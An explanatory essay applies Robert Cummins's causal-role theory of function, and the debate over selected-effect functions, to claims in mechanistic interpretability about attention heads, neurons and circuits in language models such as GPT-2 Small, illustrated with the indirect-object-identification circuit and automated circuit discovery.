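# Cummins's account of function, the objection that it is too liberal, and its use on neural networks

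## What do researchers mean when they say that part of a neural network has a function?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers in the field regularly ascribe functions to those parts, much as physiologists ascribe functions to the heart or the kidneys. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about what such statements mean in biology. The philosopher Robert Cummins gave one influential answer in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He argued that a part has a function relative to some capacity of the larger system that contains it, and that citing the function helps to explain that capacity. Much recent interpretability work is about language models, which are networks that continue a text one piece at a time, and claims about function are common in it.

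In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. An attention head carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. They ascribe "one main role" to this head. When earlier parts of the network favour repeating a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts favour a second "love", but the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does apart from this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

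L10H7 always performs the same operation, but what it contributes depends on the task. McDougall and colleagues studied its role in predicting ordinary web text, where it reduces the model's average error. Earlier researchers had studied the head on a much narrower task, completing sentences like "John and Mary went out, and Mary handed a drink to". Other heads copy forward the right answer, "John", and L10H7 lowers its score. Because the head hinders that task, the researchers classed it as a "negative" head. It also helps the network compensate for damage. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, there was less copying to suppress, and L10H7 and one similar head accounted for 39% of the network's recovery.

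Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe two groups of neurons, small units in the network's final layer, which they believe "serve a calibration function". A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. One group, the entropy neurons, makes the model less confident in its predictions while barely changing its top choice. Lower confidence improves the model's score when its top choice is wrong and worsens it when that choice is right, so a researcher who tested the model only on easy cases would have found that these neurons worsen its score.

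Other claims are more general. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, characterises neurons by their "computational functions", which it finds by tracing what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output. Nick Cammarata, one of its co-authors, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in one model "have one main job", though he added that the share depends on what one counts as "one thing". *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) is the least specific. It says that training makes each attention head "perform a function", but not what that function contributes to.

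### Three meanings of the word

"Function" can mean simply the output a part produces given certain inputs. An entropy neuron, for example, adds a vector to the network's running state, which shrinks the scores of all candidate words together. A part can make the same contribution in response to inputs that look unrelated, so even this plain sense requires distinguishing what triggers a part from what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel.

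"Function" can also mean what a part contributes to some capacity of the whole. Shrinking the scores keeps the model from being overconfident, which contributes to good calibration. To say this, researchers have to make claims about the rest of the network and what the network can do, as well as describe the neuron.

A part's function can also mean what the part is there for. Stolfo and colleagues come close to this sense when they call the entropy neurons' effect a hedging mechanism "aimed at mitigating loss spikes on confidently wrong predictions". Switching a neuron off shows what changes without it, but not why training produced it. Stolfo and colleagues also argue indirectly that these neurons are probably important to performance, because they kept large weights even though training penalised large weights. This is some evidence about why the neurons persist, but it does not single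 out hedging as the reason. McDougall and colleagues are more guarded about the head they studied, writing that they "do not know why language models form copy suppression components".

### Causal-role and selected-effect functions

In Cummins's account, a part's causal-role function is what it does that helps explain a chosen capacity of the system containing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and so contributes to an animal's capacity to deliver oxygen and nutrients to its tissues. The animal is the containing system, and the delivery of oxygen is the target capacity, the one the analysis sets out to explain. With a different target capacity, the heart gets a different function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* notes that the heart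 functions as a pump relative to circulation and as a noise maker relative to the making of sounds. Critics take this as a sign that the account assigns functions too freely. For Cummins, what a part does explains how the containing system behaves, not how the part came to be there. The same pattern of explanation works for the pistons of a car.

A part's selected-effect function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past, and that effect therefore explains why the part is there. The idea develops an analysis by the philosopher Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and left descendants with hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. The thump is a by-product because, on the usual account, having an audible heart did not help any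 animal leave more offspring. *Function and Teleology* compares the heart with windshield wipers, which are on the car because they remove water and the manufacturer wanted them to.

The two notions also differ on failure. A heart with a hole in its septum may circulate too little blood to sustain life. If functions are selected effects, that heart still has the function of pumping but performs it badly, whereas on Cummins's account it lacks the function. Nobody has to choose one notion for all purposes. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021), whose "proper functions" depend on history, says that both these and "Cummins functions" appear useful in biology. The difference matters for neural networks because interpretability experiments usually intervene on a finished network, which gives direct evidence about causal roles but much less about history.

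### The parts of a language model

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. At each position the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token a likelier continuation. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the tokens so far, then

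$$P(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. Shrinking them all towards zero by a common factor keeps their order and flattens the probabilities, which is the effect the entropy neurons have.

During its main phase of training, the model learns to give a high probability to whichever token actually comes next. The next-token loss measures how badly it does. Over $T$ predictions,

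$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

With natural logarithms, a position where the model gave the true next token a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a position where it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more to the sum. Lower loss means better prediction on average over the chosen text, but the model may still predict some kinds of text much better than others.

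A stack of layers sits between the tokens and the logits. Each position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the parts of each layer read from and add to. An attention head moves information between positions. At the current token, it assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from them to the current stream. The other main part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes a single number, its activation, from the current stream, and adds that number times a fixed output vector back to the stream. Heads, neurons and whole layers are all called components. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour.

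After the last layer, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of how widely its entries spread, and a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into logits. Entropy neurons act through this division. They write along directions that have almost no effect on the unembedding's output, so they favour no particular token. But they lengthen the residual stream vector, which makes the model divide by a larger number and shrinks every logit. An analyst who checked only which tokens a neuron directly promotes would miss them.

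### Removing a component and swapping its activation

Because components add their outputs to a shared stream, a researcher can alter one contribution and let the rest of the computation run on. Ablation replaces a component's activation in order to remove what it contributes. The replacement may be zero, or it may be the component's average activation over some body of text, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. For a final-layer neuron with activation $n$, average activation $\bar n$ and output vector $\mathbf{w}$, mean ablation changes the stream $\mathbf{x}$ to

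$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(\bar n-n)\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The researcher then scores the output with and without the change, using a number called a metric. Stolfo and colleagues used next-token loss, and they ran each ablation twice, once normally and once with the final rescaling held fixed. Fixing the rescaling made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the ablation's effect on the loss much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total effect. The experiment therefore supports a claim about how these neurons act, as well as the claim that they matter.

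Researchers can also ablate many neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) used that 2.9% as a fixed limit and measured what share of its neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within it. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. Which neurons count as dispensable here depends on how large an increase in average loss the researchers allow.

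Ablation is blunt in one respect. A component may matter to a sentence because the sentence is in English, or because it concerns a landmark, and removing the component disturbs everything it does at once. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the one the component takes on another input. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain it with the capitals of France and Germany, and the same steps apply to "The Eiffel Tower is in":

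1. In the clean run, the model gets "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which the right continuation is "Paris". The researcher stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets a corrupted prompt, a version of the original changed so that the correct answer changes or is lost. "The Colosseum is in" will do, and now the right continuation is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation, say the output of one head at the word "in", with the value from the clean run. Everything downstream computes with the swapped value.

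A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch has moved the logit difference five eighths of the way from its corrupted value towards its clean value, and the researcher concludes that this head carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the patched run for each head shows which heads matter to the contrast between the two prompts. A component that responds only to the sentence being in English has much the same activation on both prompts, so this test will miss it, though a different corrupted prompt could reveal it.

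One can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring a clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the behaviour needs the original. Suppose either of two heads can supply "Paris" by itself. Restoring either head brings the answer back, so both look important. But neither looks important when corrupted alone, because the other still supplies the answer.

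Even a component that passes several such tests may not have the function its label suggests. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke 2026) studies prompts that ask Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to add or subtract clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts the probability to less than a sixth of what it was. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's own activation across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. The head therefore has a causal role in time arithmetic, but a further test suggests that this role is not addition. Moving the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from a control prompt that did not change the requested computation raised it by 1.338.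 The head seems to carry broad context from the prompt.

In all of these procedures, the researcher has to choose a behaviour and a metric before a component's effect can count for or against that behaviour. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) makes this dependence explicit by sorting attention heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant ones according to their effect on performance at a given task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies separate small sets of heads for mathematical reasoning, code generation, swearing and rhyming. L10H7 would presumably be classed as interfering on the sentences about John and Mary and as facilitating on web text. The effects are facts about the network, and a researcher can be wrong about them, as the time-addition case shows. But researchers chose to explain rhyming, or the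 difference between Paris and Rome, which raises the question of whether they also decide which parts have functions.

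## How does Cummins define a function?

On Cummins's account, researchers choose which capacity to explain, but that choice does not settle what a part does or whether the explanation is any good. Cummins reached his definition by rejecting two assumptions that he found in almost all earlier philosophical work on functions, including the classic accounts by Carl Hempel (1959) and Ernest Nagel (1961). He labelled them (A) and (B):

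- (A) Scientists ascribe a function to a part in order to explain why the part is there.
- (B) A part performs its function by having effects that contribute to some activity or condition of the containing system.

Cummins also thinks functions involve contributions to a containing system. He objects that defenders of (B) fix the relevant activity or condition in advance and then define functions by it.

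### Does a function explain why a part is there?

If both assumptions are right, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Hempel tried to write this kind of explanation as a deduction. A vertebrate is working adequately, it can do so only if its blood circulates, and a heart would make the blood circulate, so the vertebrate has a heart. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might circulate the blood. Nagel treated the part as necessary, which makes the deduction valid but often makes a premise false, since artificial pumps can also circulate a vertebrate's blood. Cummins adds that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, yet with a healthy right kidney he could manage without it. If biologists had known only about left kidneys, Nagel's analysis would have made everything they said about the organ's function false.

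Cummins thinks repairing the deduction would not make it an explanation. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis, so biologists can infer from a plant's photosynthesis that it contains chlorophyll. Assumption (A) therefore gets the explanation backwards, since photosynthesis is evidence that the chlorophyll is there but doesn't explain why it is there.

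Cummins allows an exception for artifacts. If we say that the upright piece of a sundial is there because its shadow tells the time, we give a real explanation, since that was the maker's reason for putting it there. But suppose the upright is a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an old building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Its function is now to tell the time, but that does not explain how it got there. Cummins gives a similar example of a hollow in a rock, left by a glacier, that holds holy water. McClamrock (1993) replied in *Functional Analysis and Etiology* that the hollow's function does explain something about its presence, because it explains why that rock has a place in the ritual.

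People make sundials because of what sundials do. Cummins argues that natural selection does not give organisms hearts for a similar reason. His example is the contractile vacuole, a structure found in single-celled organisms called protozoans. In fresh water, it expels the water that keeps seeping into the cell by osmosis. Some marine protozoans also have contractile vacuoles, even though they have the opposite problem. The vacuole therefore has a different function in each group, but the explanation of its presence is "almost certainly the same". Cummins concludes that the processes that put vacuoles in protozoans are not affected by what vacuoles do. A protozoan has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one. Mutations alter such plans whether or not the result is useful, and selection can remove bad plans from a population but cannot change the plans themselves.

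McClamrock thinks the argument fails here. Mutation explains why a structure first appears, but whether the plan for it survives many generations later depends partly on what the structure did for its owners. If a more efficient heart helped animals outrun predators, its function is part of the reason their descendants have such hearts. The marine vacuoles need not count against this, because marine protozoans may have inherited them from ancestors that had excess water to remove. Past removal of water would then help to explain the vacuoles in both groups. Cummins doesn't discuss that possibility.

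The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. Cummins concedes that selection can explain why there are protozoans with vacuoles, but denies that it explains why those protozoans have them. Garson, who defends the view that functions depend on selection, thinks a function helps explain how common a trait is in a population. Zebras with stripes left more offspring because stripes deter biting flies, and this is part of why there are striped zebras now. Cummins could accept much of that and still ask why a particular zebra has stripes. Elliott Sober argued that selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has rather than different ones. In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) defended Sober against a prominent critique by Bence Nanay, arguing that Nanay had not addressed this claim. Cummins kept his position, and in the later paper *Neo-teleology*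 he attacked the doctrine that traits spread through populations because of their functions.

His definition doesn't depend on winning this dispute. It requires only that function statements explain something besides why a part is there, and McClamrock agrees that their primary use is to explain a system's capacities in terms of simpler capacities of its parts. Cummins adds that claims about survival depend on this use. Before biologists can say how the vacuole helps protozoans survive, they have to know that its removal of excess water allows the cell to have a membrane that lets oxygen in and waste out.

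### Which effects are functions?

A heart circulates blood and also makes sounds, so anyone who accepts (B) needs a way to pick out the effects that are functions. Cummins calls any theory that does this a "selected-effects" theory, meaning that a philosopher selects the effects that count by proposing a general formula. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) and *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) use the term in its current sense, in which natural selection does the selecting. Hempel's theory is among those Cummins attacks, but it is not a selected-effects theory in the current sense, because it defines functions without reference to past selection.

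If a part's function could be its contribution to any activity or condition of the system containing it, every effect the part has on that system would count as a function. The heartbeat would have the function of helping to keep the circulatory system from being entirely quiet, and the appendix would have the function of helping to keep people vulnerable to appendicitis. Hempel's formula was that a part's function is the effect that helps to keep the system in proper working order. Cummins replies that being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions, so we would need to know a protozoan's function to say what its vacuole's function is. If a protozoan has a function at all, the formula defines it by the function of some larger system that contains the protozoan, and so on. The regress either continues or stops at a system that has no function or whose function nobody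 has analysed.

One could try to stop it by naming an end that isn't itself a function, such as life or health. Cummins replies that a function need not serve such an end, since in certain salmon the functioning of the sex organs kills the individual. He adds that an effect can promote health without being a function. Adrenalin speeds up the metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but this is not a function of adrenalin secretion.

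A better proposal is that a part's functions are the effects that help an organism contribute to its species' survival. The philosopher Michael Ruse had defended a similar view. This accounts for the salmon, and it gives the vacuole the function of removing water in fresh-water protozoans only. Cummins objects that if flying only wasted pigeons' energy and no longer helped to maintain their species, perhaps because they had plenty of food, no serious predators and no need to migrate, we would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly. We probably would say that vacuoles had lost their function in fresh-water protozoans moved successfully into salt water, but that is because the vacuoles would no longer remove excess water. The pigeons would still fly, and anatomists would still want to know how.

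The pigeon example counts against defining functions by present usefulness but, as McClamrock points out, not by past usefulness, because flight helped the pigeons' ancestors survive even if it no longer helps pigeons. Cummins also has a more general objection. If the proposal assumes that organisms have the function of preserving their species, it leaves that function unanalysed. If it only describes which effects biologists call functions, it doesn't explain why they call them that. A defender of the modern selected-effect view can reply that these effects explain why the part is there. But that reply is assumption (A), so it is only as strong as the case for (A).

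### Two ways to explain a disposition

Cummins starts from the kind of explanation in which scientists use the word "function". To say that something has a function is partly to say that it has a disposition, meaning that it would behave in a certain regular way under certain conditions. Salt, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water. Cummins distinguishes two strategies for explaining a disposition.

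The subsumption strategy shows that the behaviour is an instance of a general law. Cummins's example is "elevancy", a word he takes from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy for an object's tendency to rise in water of its own accord. Let the object have mass $m$ and a volume $V$ that water cannot enter, and let $\rho$ be the density of water and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, so the net upward force on the object is

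$$f=\rho V g-mg=(\rho V-m)\,g.$$

This is positive whenever $m/V<\rho$, that is, whenever the object is less dense than water. Such an object rises when released under water. The explanation uses laws that apply to everything, plus one fact about the object, and assigns no role to any of its parts.

The analytical strategy explains a disposition by breaking it down into simpler dispositions of the system or its parts, which produce the original one when exercised in the right organisation. Cummins calls this organisation a "program", meaning anything that could be set out in a flow chart, and in this context he prefers to speak of capacities. An assembly line can produce a car, for example, because each worker or machine can complete one task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A worker can do many things, including whistle, but the worker's function is whichever capacity we cite in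 explaining how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a capacity that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function with respect to another.

Circuit diagrams in electronics are analyses of the same kind, with symbols for what each component can do and lines for how the components connect. Biologists divide an organism into systems, the systems into organs and the organs into smaller structures, ideally until the remaining capacities are simple enough for the subsumption strategy. The analysis also affects where one system ends and another begins. Cummins notes that glial cells are certainly part of the brain, but that it is open to question whether they belong to the nervous system or merely assist it. The question is open because something counts as part of the nervous system by virtue of its role in explaining capacities such as responding to stimuli and coordinating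 movement.

### The definition

When scientists explain a system's capacity in the second way, the capacities of the parts that they cite are functions. Let $s$ be the containing system and $x$ one of its parts. Let $\psi$ stand for what $s$ can do and someone wants to explain, $\phi$ for something that $x$ can do, and $A$ for an analysis of $s$'s capacity to $\psi$. Cummins's definition, number (9) in his paper, then amounts to this. Relative to $A$, the function of $x$ in $s$ is to $\phi$ if and only if:

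1. $x$ is capable of $\phi$-ing in $s$; and
2. $A$ appropriately and adequately accounts for $s$'s capacity to $\psi$, partly by citing $x$'s capacity to $\phi$ in $s$.

In the standard example, $x$ is the heart and $\phi$ is pumping. Cummins takes $s$ to be the circulatory system and $\psi$ to be transporting food, oxygen and wastes. Since $\psi$ only has to be a capacity of $s$, not a function of it, the definition avoids the regress. For example, a protozoan can keep itself from bursting whether or not protozoans have a function. The definition also works for the kidneys, because an analysis can include what the left kidney does even if the body doesn't need it.

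The first condition excludes functions that a part cannot perform. When people say that a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it cannot prevent any, they are talking about what its designer intended, and Cummins sets that use of the word aside. He offers a parallel definition for activities of a whole system. Relative to a particular recipe, for example, stirring can have the function of keeping a mixture from sticking to the pot at one point and a different function at another.

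Without the words "appropriately and adequately", the second condition would give a part a function whenever any analysis, however bad, cited something the part can do. Cummins doesn't define either word separately. "Adequately" presumably means that the analysis must be correct and yield the capacity in question. "Appropriately" concerns whether the capacity calls for the analytical strategy at all, which he discusses in the rest of the paper.

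The definition is still narrower than one that some anatomists use. Amundson and Lauder describe how Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, in 1965, counted as functions all the physical and chemical properties that arise from a part's form, including those the animal never uses. They suggested that an anatomist might study a muscle at 40% of its rest length even if it never contracts by more than 10% in the animal's life. On Cummins's definition, an unused capacity counts as a function only if it is part of an analysis of something the whole system can do.

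### The heart as a noise-maker

Cummins explains why "the heart functions as a pump" sounds right without any context, while "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong. Listeners usually assume an analysis of circulation, so speakers don't need to mention it, and no analysis in actual use appeals to the heart's noise. In footnote 21 he adds that heart sounds might have a psychological function. If psychologists explained some mental disposition partly by the heart's regular thump, calling the heart a noise-maker would not sound odd.

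He then tests the definition on an analysis he considers obviously trivial, number (10) in the paper. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and these sounds combine into a "circulatory noise" that all mammals have. The heartbeat makes this noise throb, and because the heart can beat at different rates, the noise can have different tempos. Cummins assumes this is true and asks whether it justifies saying that the heart's function is to produce a throbbing sound.

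In footnote 23 he answers that it does not, though he grants that the statement may be true relative to some other analysis. Later summaries tend to drop this qualification. Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, for example, reads Cummins as holding that an interest in the sound is enough to make the heart a noise-maker. For Cummins, investigators also need an analysis of the sound that is worth having, and (10) is a poor one. He measures the explanatory interest of an analysis in three ways:

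1. how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain;
2. how different in type they are from it;
3. how complex an organisation the analysis attributes to the system.

The third measure, the amount of organisation, tends to rise with the other two, because a wider gap between the parts and the whole takes more organisation to bridge. Cummins's best case comes from the theory of computation, which shows how parts that only store ones and zeros could make up a machine that solves logic problems. Organisation explains so much in this case that a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way, despite their different materials. A bell, at the other end of the scale, has hardly any organisation to appeal to, so we wouldn't expect its sound and a synthesizer's similar sound to have similar explanations. The circulatory noise is close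 to the bell on this scale, because the analysis explains a throbbing sound by a part that makes a throbbing sound, and explaining it by general laws instead would lose little.

All three measures compare an analysis with the capacity it explains. None of them ranks capacities by their importance to the organism or to science, so researchers are free to choose which one to explain. Amundson and Lauder call the measures "internal criteria". Cummins needs them because he has given up the external constraint of a goal known beforehand. Critics doubt that the criteria are strict enough.

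Cummins also sets no threshold for these measures. He says that there is "no black-white distinction here", and that talk of functions makes less and less sense as organisation matters less. This fits awkwardly with the "if and only if" in his definition, which seems to require a yes or a no. He could be read as denying that the heart has a noise-making function relative to (10), or as holding that it has one in so weak a sense that there is little point in mentioning it. Footnote 23 favours the first reading, but the paper's final sentence, which makes the appropriateness of function statements a matter of degree, fits the second better. In footnote 22 he insists that the distinctions are not arbitrary. He says he is "unable to take" seriously the possibility that they are, and gives no further argument against it.

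## Is finding a circuit in a language model a functional analysis?

Finding a circuit is only part of a functional analysis, which also requires explaining what each component does and how the components together produce the target capacity. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained both for one narrow task in GPT-2 Small. They don't cite Cummins, but their explanation has very nearly the form he described.

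### How GPT-2 Small picks a name

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John handed a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

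Anyone can solve these sentences in three steps: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the swapped activation affects only chosen later components. The corrupted prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. In the example sentence, the heads work as follows:

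1. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous token heads store the information that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" (that is, give it a large weight) and write its position to the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same position by another route, attending to "went" by means of the information stored there.
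3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass the position on to the name movers, which then attend less to "John". The S stands for "subject".
4. Also at "to", name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name, which raises its logit.

The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which matter mainly when researchers disable the ordinary ones, and two negative name movers, one of them L10H7, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

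Wang and colleagues then ablated every head outside the circuit, using average activations from the corrupted prompts. The logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original 3.56, though this figure depends partly on how one removes the other heads. They left the MLPs running. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The MLPs therefore contribute something the analysis doesn't describe.

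### Cummins's definition for one head

One of the three name movers is L9H9, the head numbered 9 in layer 9. Its place in Cummins's definition is easy to fill in:

| Cummins's definition | The IOI analysis |
|---|---|
| Containing system, $s$ | GPT-2 Small |
| Target capacity, $\psi$ | Completing IOI sentences with the recipient's name |
| Part, $x$ | Head L9H9 |
| What the part can do, $\phi$ | Copy the name it attends to into the prediction |
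| Analysis, $A$ | The three-step procedure, with heads assigned to each step |

Relative to this analysis, the function of L9H9 in GPT-2 Small is to copy the name it attends to. The definition first requires that the head can do this. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

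The definition also requires that the analysis adequately account for the target capacity. The 87% is some evidence that it does, and so is the model's behaviour on a new kind of sentence. If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Still, they used the procedure to predict a mistake that no one would expect from a model that identified recipients by grammar.

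Other evidence suggests that the circuit analysis is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. After they removed one such set from both, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, almost as much as the intact model's logit difference on the task. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. Cummins's account doesn't specify how incomplete an analysis can be and still support function claims.

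On Cummins's definition, L9H9 can have a function even if other heads can replace it, like the left kidney in his example. Disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) interprets Cummins's scheme as requiring each sub-capacity to be necessary for the whole. Copying the name may well be necessary in this sense, but no particular head is. The backup heads' role in an undamaged model is less clear, since a smaller circuit without them, and without several other heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. They have a clearer function relative to a different target capacity, the model's capacity to keep doing the task after damage.

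### How the analysis scores on Cummins's measures

Cummins gives no way to quantify his three measures of explanatory interest, but the IOI analysis does well on the first because its parts are much less sophisticated than the capacity it explains. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, right or wrong, and the other heads determine which name that is.

Wang and colleagues showed this by changing only the output of the S-inhibition heads. This output carries two kinds of information, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the repeated name. Let $p$ be 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Let $t$ be 1 if the identity information is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it concerns the other name. The logit difference is then approximately

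$$2.31\,p+0.99\,t.$$

In this formula, which has a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference, position matters more than twice as much as identity. Reversing both gave a measured logit difference of −3.16, a margin for "John" almost as large as the normal margin for "Mary". The name movers kept their capacity to copy names but copied the wrong one.

The score on the second measure, difference in type, depends on how we describe the target capacity. If the capacity is identifying indirect objects, the difference is large, because the heads match tokens and pass on positions, and none of them is said to analyse grammar. But the sentences with two Marys suggest a simpler capacity, finding a name that occurs only once, and matching tokens is closer in type to that. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) warns that the same behaviour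 can result from different capacities and that, because models exploit shortcuts, the real capacity may be less interesting than the task's name suggests. The simpler description may understate the model's capacity, however, since the model still favoured the right name in about 77% of the sentences with two Marys.

The third measure is the complexity of the organisation, which is much greater in the IOI analysis than in Cummins's bell. The heads must act in a certain order and at particular words, and two separate routes supply the position of the first "John". Rearranging the same capacities would not give the right answer. Much of the explanation therefore depends on the organisation, although the program is still simple compared with the ones Cummins had in mind when he wrote about machines that solve logic problems.

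### When the analysis has parts but no capacities

The fit is looser when researchers find a circuit automatically. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher chooses a set of prompts, a set of corrupted prompts and the kind of component to study. ACDC then treats the network as a graph $G$, whose edges are the connections between components, and prunes a copy of it, $H$, working back from the output. At each edge, it replaces what passes along the connection with the value from a corrupted prompt, which gives a smaller graph $H_{\text{new}}$. It removes the edge for good if

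$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the pruned graph's predictions are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

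The result shows which parts matter and how they connect, like one of Cummins's electronic diagrams with the lines drawn in and the symbols left blank. It therefore supplies candidates for $x$ but no $\phi$. Conmy and colleagues recognise this and leave the interpretation of each component to a later step. Filling the gap by giving each edge the capacity to change the metric by a certain amount would be as trivial as Cummins's analysis of the circulatory noise, because it would explain a score by contributions to the same score.

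Comparing circuits can have the same limitation. According to *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), researchers typically compare circuits by how much their components overlap, although some also test whether one task's circuit can perform another task. Overlap alone reveals little about function, because two tasks can share a head that contributes something different to each, or use different heads for the same job.

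Assigning capacities to the parts takes further experiments, and experts sometimes get it wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that receives a known circuit, runs experiments on each component and proposes a role for it. They compared its answers with experts' descriptions of six published circuits. The agent did fairly well, though the model behind it had memorised the IOI circuit. Some of the disagreements suggested that the experts were wrong. For example, earlier researchers had described one head in another model's IOI circuit as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Over 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Cummins could set aside the result on general text, since a head may do one thing in IOI sentences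 and another elsewhere, but the agent's results are harder to set aside because it began from IOI sentences.

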